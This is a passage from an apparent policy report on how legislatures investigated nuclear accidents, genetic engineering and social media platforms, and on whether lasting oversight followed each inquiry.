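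The other four answers arrived in December, after the experts had held further meetings. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote that it "would assign a greater uncertainty to the results" than the study had. This admission was important because the committee was not hostile to nuclear power, and in the same letter it repeated its view that existing reactors posed no undue risk to the public. Udall had got the regulator's own advisers on record against a central claim of the study by sending a letter, without a subpoena.

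In January 1977 the subcommittee's staff published their own critique, *Observations on the Reactor Safety Study*. Udall sent it to the NRC on March 14 and asked for a new summary from a group that would include outsiders and critics. He complained that the NRC had created "a misleading impression of the certainty and comprehensiveness of its conclusions", as Bartel quotes him. On April 4 the NRC's chairman, Marcus Rowden, refused to commission a new summary, arguing that the old one would still represent its authors' views whatever another group wrote. But he agreed to an independent review of the criticisms and of the method, which turned out to be much more thorough than rewriting the summary would have been.

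The review's charter, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1977) filed with Congress that July, allowed about $30,000, half a year of one person's work, some eight meetings and five months. The seven reviewers took more than a year. They included past critics and defenders of the study, and their chairman was Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. An obvious weakness was that Levine, who had helped to run the study and now headed the NRC's research, recruited Lewis and chose the members with him. Lewis wrote afterwards that the commissioners had never tried to influence the group, and its conclusions make that easy to believe.

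Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the probability of a core melt estimated in Rasmussen's study was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study greatly understated the possible error. The data were often inadequate, the treatment of common-cause failures was weak, and some of the statistics were wrong. In one case Rasmussen's team had averaged two limits that differed by a factor of a million. The reviewers also found that the NRC had handled outside criticism of the draft badly, and that the executive summary described the study poorly and understated both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty about their likelihood.

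Lewis's group still wanted the NRC to make more use of event trees and fault trees, particularly to rank dangers and set research priorities. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that these tools could show with high confidence that core melts were very unlikely. Lewis later said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that his group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk. The group objected to the study's claim of precision.

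On January 18, 1979, the NRC accepted these findings. In a statement that Chairman Hendrie (1979) sent to Udall and two other subcommittee chairs, the commissioners withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary". They no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable, and they agreed that the original peer review had been inadequate. They told staff to send the Lewis report to everyone known to have received the study and to enclose it with any future copy, but to keep using the study's method where the data were good enough.

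The process took 31 months from the hearing. Scientists had criticised the study since the draft appeared, so the subcommittee did not discover its flaws. Udall's contribution was to put the criticisms to people the NRC could not easily dismiss and to keep asking until it gave a formal answer. The effect of his work is unusually clear because the NRC said in its own statement that it formed the Lewis group in response to his letters.

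Newspapers reported the correction as the NRC disowning its safety study, which made it easy to overlook the parts that were right. Lewis and colleagues had warned that the NRC was paying too little attention to Rasmussen's findings about small leaks and human error. Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a small leak and human error caused the accident at Three Mile Island, the worst in the history of American commercial nuclear power.

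### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators failed at Three Mile Island's second reactor. A maintenance error kept the backup pumps from taking over. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open, letting cooling water escape, while the control panel seemed to show that the valve had closed. Operators misunderstood the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted, but little radiation reached the public.

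Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-member commission chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. A president cannot give such a body the power to compel evidence, so Congress passed a resolution allowing it to issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. The staff took more than 150 depositions, and the commission reported in October 1979, about six months after it began.

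The inquiry's most damaging finding came from the internal papers of the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open in another of the company's reactors, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer realised what could happen at full power, and in early 1978 he urged the company to give its customers clearer instructions. The company had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

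The commissioners concluded that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor if people had not interfered with it. They blamed poor training, confusing control rooms and, above all, attitudes at the NRC and in the industry. At a joint hearing of the U.S. Congress, a member welcomed the findings as a "striking indictment" of the NRC and the industry, and added that Congress was on trial too.

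Congress's own investigators worked more slowly and on narrower questions. In 1980 staff of the Senate's nuclear subcommittee, which Gary Hart chaired, published a report on the accident and the clean-up. In 1981 Udall's staff published a study of what the plant's managers had told the authorities on the first day. It concluded that the managers had not passed on information they knew was a sign of how serious the accident was. The NRC's investigators, working from much the same record, agreed that the company had not been fully forthcoming but found no intention to withhold information. The documents and interviews established who knew what, but not why they kept it to themselves.

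The NRC then tightened its requirements for training, control rooms and emergency plans, and Congress wrote emergency planning into the agency's authorisation law in 1980. Carter rejected the commission's proposal to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but he strengthened the chairman's role. In late 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which still inspects plants and grades their performance. The institute keeps those grades confidential, and although its work is a lasting form of oversight, it does not regularly provide lawmakers with information.

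### The Diet's commission on Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and then a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The running reactors shut down as designed, but the flood disabled the emergency power, and three cores melted. The government set up its own investigation, but many members of the Diet, Japan's parliament, did not trust the executive to investigate itself. So that autumn the Diet passed a law to create an independent commission, the first in its history.

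The commission had ten members from outside the Diet, including its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former president of the Science Council of Japan. It could call witnesses and request documents, and if someone refused, it could ask the Diet to use its constitutional power of investigation. This was a little like the Kemeny arrangement, with the legislature lending its authority to outsiders. The commission held almost all its meetings in public, broadcast them live, and questioned the former prime minister, Naoto Kan. In about six months, the members and their staff interviewed more than 1,100 people.

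They also surveyed the people affected, which legislative inquiries seldom do. More than 10,000 evacuees replied, and over 2,000 plant workers answered a separate questionnaire. The evacuees' answers showed that only about a fifth of residents in the plant's host town knew there had been an accident when the government ordered the first evacuation on the evening of March 11. Even if an official had testified truthfully that the warnings had gone out, the survey would still have shown that most people had not received them.

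Kurokawa's commission reported in July 2012 and called the accident man-made. It found that regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all its electricity. It also found that in the 1990s a government safety body had asked the operators themselves to write the reasons why it didn't need rules on long power failures. The commission called this relationship regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises.

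Some of the conclusions are open to dispute. The commission could not rule out that the earthquake had damaged the first reactor before the tsunami arrived, but in 2014 Japan's new regulator attributed that reactor's loss of emergency power to the flood. Critics also objected to Kurokawa's preface to the English edition, arguing that blaming Japanese habits such as obedience to authority meant no particular official or manager was responsible. The commission's interview records went to the Diet's library, where they stayed closed for years, so outsiders could not easily check the findings against them.

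The commission made seven recommendations. The first was that the Diet should set up a permanent committee, with independent expert advisers, to supervise the nuclear regulator. The lower house created a special committee on nuclear issues in early 2013 and added an advisory board of outside experts in 2017. This is weaker than what the commission recommended, because the house has to renew special committees. The Diet also did not pass a general law for similar independent inquiries in future, which was another of the recommendations. The biggest reform was a new and more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority, which began work in September 2012. The Diet passed the law for it in June, two weeks before the commission reported, so the public hearings may have influenced the debate but the final report cannot have.

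### The four questions

| Case | What was new to lawmakers? | How did they get it? | What did they use it for? | What was still running years later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout hearings, 1957 and 1959 | Scientists' disagreement over small doses, and a faster rate of fallout | Public testimony and a Defense Department letter | Probably helped the case for a separate council on radiation limits | The council, until the Environmental Protection Agency took over its work in 1970 |
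| WASH-740 and its update | The scale of a worst-case accident | Studies that the AEC carried out at the committee's request | The first informed the liability law; the second had no public use for eight years | No routine of publishing such estimates |
| Reactor Safety Study | Expert agreement that the study understated its uncertainty | A hearing, written questions, a staff critique and outside reviewers | To make the NRC withdraw its endorsement | Peer review of risk estimates, and wider use of the method |
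| Three Mile Island | An ignored warning from 1978, and what managers knew on the first day | Sworn depositions and internal documents | Emergency planning law; the NRC used the findings for new rules | Emergency plans and confidential inspections by the industry |
| Fukushima | Earlier knowledge of the tsunami risk, and late warnings to residents | Interviews, documents and surveys | Little that anyone can trace to the final report | A special committee of the lower house and its advisers |

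The Reactor Safety Study is the strongest example of usable knowledge, because one can trace every step from Udall's hearing to the NRC's statement. It is a weaker example of lasting oversight. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment in all its regulatory work, as far as the data allowed, but Rasmussen, Levine and the accident at Three Mile Island contributed more to that policy than the subcommittee, which had pressed mainly for honesty about the numbers.

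Congress learned from Three Mile Island and oversight followed, though Congress shares the credit with a presidential commission and an industry that feared another accident. Japan's Diet learned a great deal about the Fukushima accident but did not clearly use it. The unpublished update to WASH-740 neither informed Congress nor led to oversight, even though the committee that requested it had a stronger legal right to information than any of the later investigators.

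## What did inquiries into biotechnology find out, and did oversight follow?

Legislators investigating nuclear accidents depended on agencies and companies that were often reluctant to share information. With genetic engineering, the scientists who developed it were the first to warn that it might be dangerous. Congress had to decide how far to trust them, both when they gave the warning and when many of them withdrew it two years later.

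### Congress and recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, American biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually put this recombinant DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, which copied it as it multiplied. Some biologists feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and start an epidemic. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists called for a worldwide pause in such experiments. The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and voted to replace the pause with safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, developed these into detailed guidelines, which it issued in June 1976. Scientists who ignored the guidelines could lose NIH funding, but the guidelines did not bind companies.

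Senator Edward Kennedy held a first set of hearings two months after Asilomar, according to Time's *Doomsday*. He objected that the scientists had been making public policy "in private" (quoted in Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017, *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*). Kennedy and two Republican senators proposed a commission to study new biomedical research, including recombinant DNA. The Senate passed the bill in May 1976, but it died in the House.

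The argument continued after the NIH issued its guidelines. Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended recombinant DNA research at its universities for seven months while a citizens' board studied the risks, and other cities and states considered rules of their own. Fredrickson, then the NIH's director, recounts in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a new law could apply the guidelines to every laboratory. The administration drafted one, and Kennedy introduced it on April 1, 1977, then rewrote it radically. Fredrickson counted twelve bills on the subject in that Congress.

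By the summer there were two main bills, which Sullivan, the science editor of the New York Times, compared in *Legislating the Laboratories*. Kennedy's bill would have created an eleven-member national commission with power to license and inspect laboratories. Six of its members had to be people who had never worked in biological research. The House bill left regulation to the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare and let local safety committees do the inspections. One bill set fines of up to $10,000 a day, and the other set fines of up to $50,000.

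Committees kept taking evidence while they worked on the bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) covers twelve days of hearings between March and September, with witnesses on both sides. Ray Thornton, a Democrat from Arkansas, chaired the subcommittee.

In November 1977 a Senate subcommittee under Adlai Stevenson III examined a breach of the guidelines. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had cloned an insulin gene using a plasmid, a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, which the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and started again with a different plasmid. The university's safety committee learned of the breach only months later, and the NIH found out when a journalist from *Science* called. The subcommittee took the scientists through the events step by step and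 questioned Fredrickson about the NIH's slow reaction. Fredrickson resolved afterwards to tighten enforcement in the next version of the guidelines. The hearing put a detailed account on the public record. It also showed that the NIH depended on researchers to report their own problems, a weakness that would matter again in 1999.

### New evidence and organised lobbying

In June 1977 about 50 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, for an NIH workshop on whether K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could become dangerous. They heard about tests on human volunteers, which suggested that the strain could not establish itself outside the laboratory. Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts University then wrote to Fredrickson that the participants unanimously agreed inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama reported that he had created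 a crippled version of the strain that could multiply only under special laboratory conditions, as he had promised at Asilomar. Fredrickson later admitted that the molecular biologists who wrote the first guidelines should have consulted experts on infection, who understood better how unlikely an epidemic was.

Scientists used the new evidence to oppose the bills. At two research conferences that summer, 277 participants signed protests. One protest argued that nobody had found any sign of actual danger and that the rules could deprive society of improvements in health and farming.

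*Red Tape and DNA*, Chira's June 1978 article in Harvard's student newspaper, describes how universities also organised. Harvard and two others formed a group called "Friends of DNA", which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. After Harvard withdrew its support from a weakened House bill, the committee chairman, Harley Staggers, asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Congressional staff found errors in the draft, and another member produced the version that the committee eventually approved.

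Harvard wanted a federal law that would override local rules such as those in Cambridge. Kennedy wanted to let cities and states set stricter standards than the federal government, but by mid-1978 aides expected the Senate bill to fail without an override clause. In late May, Kennedy and Stevenson asked the health secretary, Joseph Califano, whether existing public health law allowed him to impose the guidelines on everyone, but the department's lawyers doubted that it did.

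Congress passed no legislation, but in December 1978 Califano approved revised guidelines and told agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use their existing powers to apply the guidelines to companies. The new version exempted many experiments, relaxed the precautions for others and added a procedure for further changes. Califano also added more non-scientists to the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which oversaw the guidelines. Thornton, who had left Congress, became its chairman.

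### Did the evidence persuade Congress, or did the lobbyists?

One reading is that lawmakers learned the risk was lower than they had feared. Bills lost support after the Falmouth workshop, and several scientists who had first called for caution had changed their minds. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the advisory committee, notes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that several industrialised countries relaxed their rules at roughly the same time. This makes it less likely that Harvard's lobbying alone explains the outcome, though biologists and companies everywhere had similar interests. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that no laboratory accidentally created a new epidemic germ in three decades of such research, although members of Congress could not have known that in 1978.

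The other explanation is that lobbyists defeated the bills. Gorbach's letter concerned only the risk that one strain would cause an epidemic. It did not show that altered bacteria could never harm the person who swallowed them, or that other organisms were safe. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that the NIH had no programme to measure the risks and was weakening its guidelines "without any scientific criteria whatsoever". Government scientists had, however, planned a direct test, in which they would put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and expose mice to it. Opponents sued to stop the experiment, a court rejected the suit in March 1978, and the reassuring results appeared in 1979, after the bills had died.

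Both readings explain part of what happened. If members had still expected an epidemic, a dispute over local powers would probably not have stopped them from passing a law. But the new evidence could not settle that dispute, which was the main obstacle to an agreement in 1978. The National Library of Medicine attributes the lack of a law to divisions in Congress, where some members wanted strict penalties while others trusted scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local governments. Spivak and colleagues add that ethical objections may never have been strong enough to win a majority, and that the benefits were becoming obvious. In September 1978, Genentech announced that scientists had made human insulin using recombinant DNA. Lawmakers also had less reason to act because the federal government funded most of the research, so the NIH could already influence it through grants.

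Much of the learning happened at the NIH, where scientists could test claims and revise rules without waiting for Congress. The congressional hearings helped by forcing the NIH to defend its decisions in public. But the most influential evidence came from the NIH's own workshop, and Congress set up no new routine for following the research.

### Gore's hearings on human genetic engineering

In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease by inserting new genes into their cells. He had no authorisation, and the NIH penalised him by restricting his research funding. Religious leaders were already worried about germ-line changes, which patients could pass on to their children. A presidential commission on medical ethics issued its report on the subject, *Splicing Life*, on November 16, 1982. That same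 day, Representative Al Gore, who chaired a House investigations subcommittee, opened three days of hearings.

The commission argued that using genes to treat a patient's own disease had much in common with using ordinary drugs. It suggested several ways to oversee such treatment, including giving the job to the NIH's advisory committee, which accepted. In 1984 and 1985 a working group under Walters drew up "The Points to Consider", the guidelines by which the committee would judge each proposed trial. Researchers carried out the first authorised gene transfer in a human patient in 1990. The committee's reviews were public, while the FDA assessed the same trials in private.

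The commission had already written the proposal when Gore's hearings began, but the hearings gave its report an immediate audience in Congress and kept members interested in the subject. *Human gene therapy and congress* describes further debate in 1983, when Senator Mark Hatfield sponsored a resolution against germ-line treatment, and notes that Gore later requested a study from the Office of Technology Assessment. Gore also introduced a bill in 1983 to create a new commission on human genetic engineering. Two years later, Congress set up a Biomedical Ethics Board made up of its own members, but disputes over abortion paralysed it, and it closed within five years.

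The NIH committee lasted longer. In 1996 the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, tried to abolish it, partly because the FDA had built up its own expertise. It survived after scientists and others objected, but from 1997 it could no longer approve or reject trials.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

On September 17, 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of an inherited liver disorder, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers had given him a corrective gene inside a modified adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds. By early 2000, more than 4,000 patients had taken part in gene transfer trials, according to Steinbrook's account of the case. NIH guidelines required researchers to report serious adverse events, including deaths, life-threatening episodes, hospital stays and surgery.

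After the death, researchers sent the NIH many late reports. California Healthline's *Gene Therapy* gave the total as 691 serious adverse events, 652 of which researchers had not previously reported to the NIH. They had therefore reported 39, or 5.6 percent, on time. The NIH later raised the total for adenovirus trials to 970, according to California Healthline's *Human Trials*, so the 5.6 percent applies only to the first count.

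The numbers are evidence of a failure to report, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous the treatment was. Many patients in such trials were already very ill and might have died or gone to hospital anyway. Many of the late reports did not explain the cause of death. Researchers also had a separate duty to report to the FDA, so it may have known about some of the 652 events. But the NIH had not noticed that more than nine in ten of the reports it should have received were missing.

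At a hearing he held on February 2, 2000, Senator Bill Frist, a former transplant surgeon, called the system for protecting patients a "multisystem failure". Gelsinger's father, Paul, testified that he had been "misled", as California Healthline reported. The Daily Princetonian (2000) reported that the NIH admitted to the 652 missing reports after Frist pressed it to re-examine its procedures, so the subcommittee probably helped to bring out the figures, though it did not compile them.

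In March 2000 the NIH and the FDA announced stricter monitoring of trials and regular symposia where researchers would share safety data. Frist's subcommittee held another hearing on May 25, where Raub (2000), a health department official, testified about the department's efforts to improve oversight. In July an NIH working group's report, *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), made recommendations on reviewing trials and reporting adverse events. The NIH then aligned its reporting rules more closely with the FDA's and, in 2004, opened a database of gene therapy trials that the public could search.

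These changes did not require a new law, and the NIH could reverse them without one. In 2019 it stopped asking researchers to submit gene therapy trials and safety reports, arguing that the field had matured and that its reviews duplicated the FDA's. It left oversight of the trials to the FDA and local committees, and broadened its advisory committee's role to cover new technologies in general. Frist's hearings led to almost two decades of better reporting to the NIH, but after 2019 researchers sent safety reports mainly to the FDA, which keeps most of them confidential.

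### Experts who vote: the German Enquete commission

In an Enquete commission of Germany's Bundestag, outside experts vote on the report alongside members of parliament. The parties nominate the experts, so the commission is not neutral. But the experts have more influence than witnesses at a hearing and can question the other participants over months. Congress has sometimes set up commissions of members and outsiders too, such as its National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology.

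In 1984 the Bundestag created an Enquete commission on the opportunities and risks of gene technology. West Germany, like the United States, had relied on guidelines that applied mainly to publicly funded research. In its January 1987 report, the commission recommended legally binding safety rules for laboratories and production plants.

The Bundestag did not adopt a resolution on the report until October 1989, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung, Technologie und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (1992). It then asked the government to explain how it was carrying out the resolution, and the government answered in December 1990. By then the Genetic Engineering Act had been in force for five months. The Act sorts work with altered organisms into four safety levels and requires laboratories and plants to notify the authorities or obtain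 a permit.

The idea of binding rules goes back to the commission, and a Bundestag motion calling for such an Act quoted its recommendation word for word. The urgency came from other events. In November 1989 a court in the state of Hesse blocked a plant where the chemical company Hoechst planned to make insulin with genetically modified bacteria, because no statute authorised the technology. Companies that had seen little need for a law now wanted one quickly. In April 1990 the European Community also adopted two directives on genetically modified organisms, which West Germany would have had to put into law anyway.

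Under the Act, authorities keep records of approved facilities, and an expert commission on biological safety publishes regular reports on its work. Parliament also continued its own studies. In June 1990 its research committee asked the Bundestag's new technology assessment office to examine the scientific and legal disputes about safety, which led to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Biologische Sicherheit bei der Nutzung der Gentechnik* (1994).

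The Bundestag used the format again for artificial intelligence between 2018 and 2020. Its commission had 38 members, half of them experts, and split into six project groups to study the use of AI in different policy areas. It produced a report of about 800 pages, according to the SPD-Fraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020), a statement from one of the governing parties.

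Some members worried that the report would come too late. In questions to the government published that April (Deutscher Bundestag, 2020), they asked for the commission's recommendations to influence policy at once, before decisions elsewhere made them irrelevant. Hoffmann (2020), in *Nicht besonders clever*, criticised the commission for having no convincing answers on AI and journalism. The report gave members a broad survey of the technology, but few later decisions clearly depended on it. The main binding rules on AI in Germany came from the European Union, which proposed them in 2021, and the report appeared two years before ChatGPT changed what most people meant by AI.

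### How a committee changed a draft bill in Britain

After a committee has examined a draft bill, the UK government replies in writing and then introduces a final text. A reader can compare the draft, the reply and the final text to see which changes followed the committee's advice, which is much harder after an ordinary hearing. A joint committee of both Houses later examined the draft Online Safety Bill in the same way.

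In May 2007 the government published the draft Human Tissue and Embryos Bill, which would update a 1990 law on fertility treatment and embryo research. A joint committee reported at the end of July with 31 recommendations, and ministers replied in October.

The clearest change was that the government dropped its plan to merge the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research, with the Human Tissue Authority, which oversees the use of human tissue. The joint committee had rejected the merger, as the Progress Educational Trust's *Reproducing regulation* reported. The government also renamed the bill because it no longer dealt with both bodies.

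The government also relaxed the limits on inter-species embryos. Scientists wanted, for example, to put the nucleus of a human cell into an animal egg with its own nucleus removed, because human eggs for research were scarce. The joint committee was only partly responsible for this change. An earlier inquiry by the House of Commons science committee had already recommended a more liberal approach. The government told the UK Parliament's Select Committee on Science and Technology that it had accepted the principle when it published the draft, before the joint committee sat.

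Ministers rejected other advice. The committee had argued that the state was complicit in a lie when a child's birth certificate did not record that the child was conceived with donated eggs or sperm. The government refused to require certificates to record this, according to BBC News' *Children donor awareness rejected* (2007). It also kept its plan to stop telling clinics to consider a child's "need for a father", although the committee wanted to keep the idea in a modified form. After further debate, Parliament replaced the phrase with "supportive parenting" in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008.

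The committee reported less than three months after the draft. Its job was to judge a proposal, and most of what it gathered was informed opinion about how the new system would work. It helped to preserve two existing regulators, which also survived a 2010 plan to abolish them.

### The four questions

| Case | What was new to lawmakers? | How did they get it? | What did they use it for? | What was still running years later? |
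|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1975–78 | Evidence that an epidemic was unlikely, and details of a breach of the guidelines | Public hearings, an NIH workshop and scientists' letters | It weakened the case for a law; the breach led the NIH to tighten enforcement | The NIH's guidelines and advisory committee, which Congress did not create |
| Gore's hearings, 1982 | Options for overseeing gene therapy | A presidential commission's report and testimony | They supported the NIH committee's new role, which the commission had proposed | Public review of trials, in weaker form after 1997, until 2019 |
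| Gene therapy, 2000 | Researchers had failed to report 652 of the first 691 adverse events to the NIH | Late reports that the NIH gathered, with pressure from Frist | To press the NIH and the FDA for stricter monitoring | Reports to the NIH until 2019, and to the FDA since |
| German gene technology commission, 1984–87 | A detailed case for binding safety rules | More than two years of joint work with experts | A motion for a Genetic Engineering Act quoted it | The Act, its permits and its expert commission |
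| German AI commission, 2018–20 | A broad survey of AI's uses | Six groups of members and experts | Little that anyone can trace to the report | No body or duty that clearly came from it |
| UK draft bill, 2007 | Objections to the merger, and arguments over embryo research | Evidence on a published text | To drop the merger and relax research limits | Two separate regulators, both older than the inquiry |

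The gene therapy hearing comes closest to passing both tests, because the missing reports were a new and countable finding and the agencies changed their practice. Its weakness is that the oversight depended on NIH policy. Germany's gene technology commission produced no comparable discovery, but its main proposal became law, so a minister could not end the system with an administrative notice. Guidelines did have an advantage in the 1970s, because the NIH could loosen them as scientists learned more, while the American bills would have fixed detailed controls in law just as the evidence was changing.

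## What did inquiries into social media find out, and did oversight follow?

Federal agencies paid for much of the early research on nuclear power and recombinant DNA, so Congress could at least ask them for it. No public agency played a similar role in social media, where the companies held nearly all the data. Between 2017 and 2021, legislators tried to get this information by questioning a chief executive, passing company data to outside researchers, collecting internal documents, hearing from a former employee, and taking evidence on a draft law.

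### Questioning Mark Zuckerberg

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. A researcher's personality quiz had collected information about the roughly 270,000 people who installed it and about their friends. Facebook put the total at up to 87 million. Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed to testify. Forty-four senators from the Commerce and Judiciary committees questioned him on April 10, for up to five minutes each. The next day about 55 members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had four minutes each. Each chamber had around 220 minutes in total, but few members could press him on an answer before their turn ended.

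Senator Orrin Hatch asked how Facebook could last if its users did not pay for it, and Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." Many viewers took the exchange as proof that senators did not understand the business, although Hatch may only have been leading up to his next point. Other members learned more. Zuckerberg told Senator Patrick Leahy that Facebook could not have banned Cambridge Analytica in 2015 because the firm was not using its services. After a break he corrected himself, saying his staff had told him that the firm began advertising later that year, so Facebook could have banned it. In the House, Zuckerberg confirmed to Representative Ben Luján that Facebook collected data about people who had never joined, and said it did so for security.

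Zuckerberg often promised at the hearings that his team would follow up, and the written answers were more detailed than the hearings. In June Facebook sent more than 450 pages to the two Senate committees and 747 pages to the House committee. Facebook had said that it stopped apps from collecting data about users' friends in May 2015, but its House answers listed 61 companies that had received up to six months longer. They also named 52 hardware and software companies with which it had shared user data under special arrangements. Journalists had already revealed the deals with device makers, so the committee mainly added names. In December the New York Times reported, from internal records, that data-sharing deals had covered more than 150 companies. Facebook replied that its partners could not use the data without people's permission. The written questions got lists of companies from Facebook,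 but Facebook could still decide how broadly to interpret them.

Congress passed no privacy law after the hearings. Zuckerberg endorsed the Honest Ads Act, which would have made platforms disclose who paid for political advertisements, but it did not pass. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, fined Facebook $5 billion and ordered outside assessments of its privacy programme for 20 years. But the FTC had announced its investigation before Zuckerberg testified, and it was enforcing its 2012 settlement with Facebook.

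### Giving platform data to outside researchers

The Senate Intelligence Committee asked the narrower question of what the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed online as Americans, had done around the 2016 election. At a hearing in November 2017, lawyers for Facebook, Twitter and Google gave the committee their own totals for the agency's activity. To check these totals, the committee obtained the posts from the companies and gave them to two research teams. One team combined Oxford University's Computational Propaganda Project with Graphika, a firm that maps online networks. The other was led by New Knowledge, a Texas cybersecurity firm. Both reports came out on December 17, 2018.

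New Knowledge's team counted about 10.4 million tweets, 1,100 YouTube videos, 116,000 Instagram posts and 61,500 Facebook posts. It found 187 million engagements (likes, comments, shares and similar reactions) on Instagram and 77 million on Facebook. Until then, public discussion had concentrated on Facebook and the advertisements that the Russians had bought there. The team classified 30 of the 81 Facebook pages as addressing Black Americans and 25 as addressing people on the political right. The Oxford team tracked monthly post volumes and showed that activity on several platforms rose after the election. Ordinary users had shared the Facebook posts nearly 31 million times.

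Engagement counts do not show whether posts changed votes, and one person can produce hundreds of engagements. In a 2023 article in *Nature Communications*, Eady and colleagues tested the effect of the Russian posts on Twitter, using the accounts of about 1,500 Americans who had also answered surveys during the campaign. One percent of these users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to the posts, and the researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study did not cover Instagram, where engagement was greatest.

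The companies had decided which accounts were Russian, so neither team could look for ones the companies had missed. The Oxford team complained that Google had supplied material in a format that computers could not easily read. Two days after publication, the New York Times reported that New Knowledge's chief executive had taken part in an experiment that imitated Russian tactics in Alabama's 2017 Senate race. This did not change the counts, but it would have damaged the committee's case much more if New Knowledge had been the only team.

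The committee published its own volume on social media in October 2019. That December, Congress passed an intelligence law that created a centre to coordinate work on foreign influence and allowed the director of national intelligence to fund an independent body to analyse platform data. The centre opened in 2022, and in August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would dismantle it. Congress never required companies to supply researchers with data. Twitter ended free data access for most researchers in 2023, and in 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle, a tool that academics and journalists had used to follow posts. Researchers repeating the 2018 studies today would have less data than the committee's teams did.

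### Collecting documents on market power

In June 2019 the House antitrust subcommittee, chaired by David Cicilline, began investigating Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. A small staff gathered nearly 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people, including competitors and former employees. Private interviews reached some sellers and app developers who would not have testified in public because they feared that a platform would punish them. The staff included Lina Khan, a legal scholar known for an article on Amazon. After seven hearings, the majority's staff published a report of about 450 pages in October 2020.

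The documents let members put specific questions to the heads of all four companies on July 29, 2020. The subcommittee had emails from 2012 in which Facebook's finance chief asked Zuckerberg whether one aim of buying Instagram was to "neutralize a potential competitor". Zuckerberg replied that it was partly that and partly to improve Facebook's products. Less than an hour later, he wrote again to deny that he meant to stop Instagram from competing. At the hearing he pointed out that the FTC had reviewed the purchase and let it proceed. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, whether staff used data about independent sellers to design Amazon's own products. Bezos said the company had a policy against this but he could not guarantee that nobody had ever broken it.

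In June 2021, members of both parties introduced bills based on the report, and the House Judiciary Committee approved six. The most ambitious would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products or from owning businesses that compete with their customers. Neither chamber held a floor vote on these bills. In December 2022, Congress passed two modest bills, which raised the fees for large mergers and let state attorneys general keep their antitrust cases in the courts they had chosen.

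The courts have had more influence on the companies. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a federal judge rejected a breakup of Google's advertising technology business in September 2026. The government had won the case but did not get the remedy it most wanted.

| Company and subject | Government's case began | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, search | October 2020 | Google lost in 2024. In 2025 a judge refused to make it sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some data with rivals. Both sides appealed. |
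| Facebook (now Meta), purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp | December 2020 | Meta won in November 2025, and the FTC appealed. |
| Google, advertising technology | January 2023 | Google lost in 2025. In September 2026 a judge rejected a breakup. |
| Amazon, treatment of sellers | September 2023 | The court set a trial for February 2027. |
| Apple, control of the iPhone | March 2024 | Apple failed to get the case dismissed in 2025 and awaits trial. |

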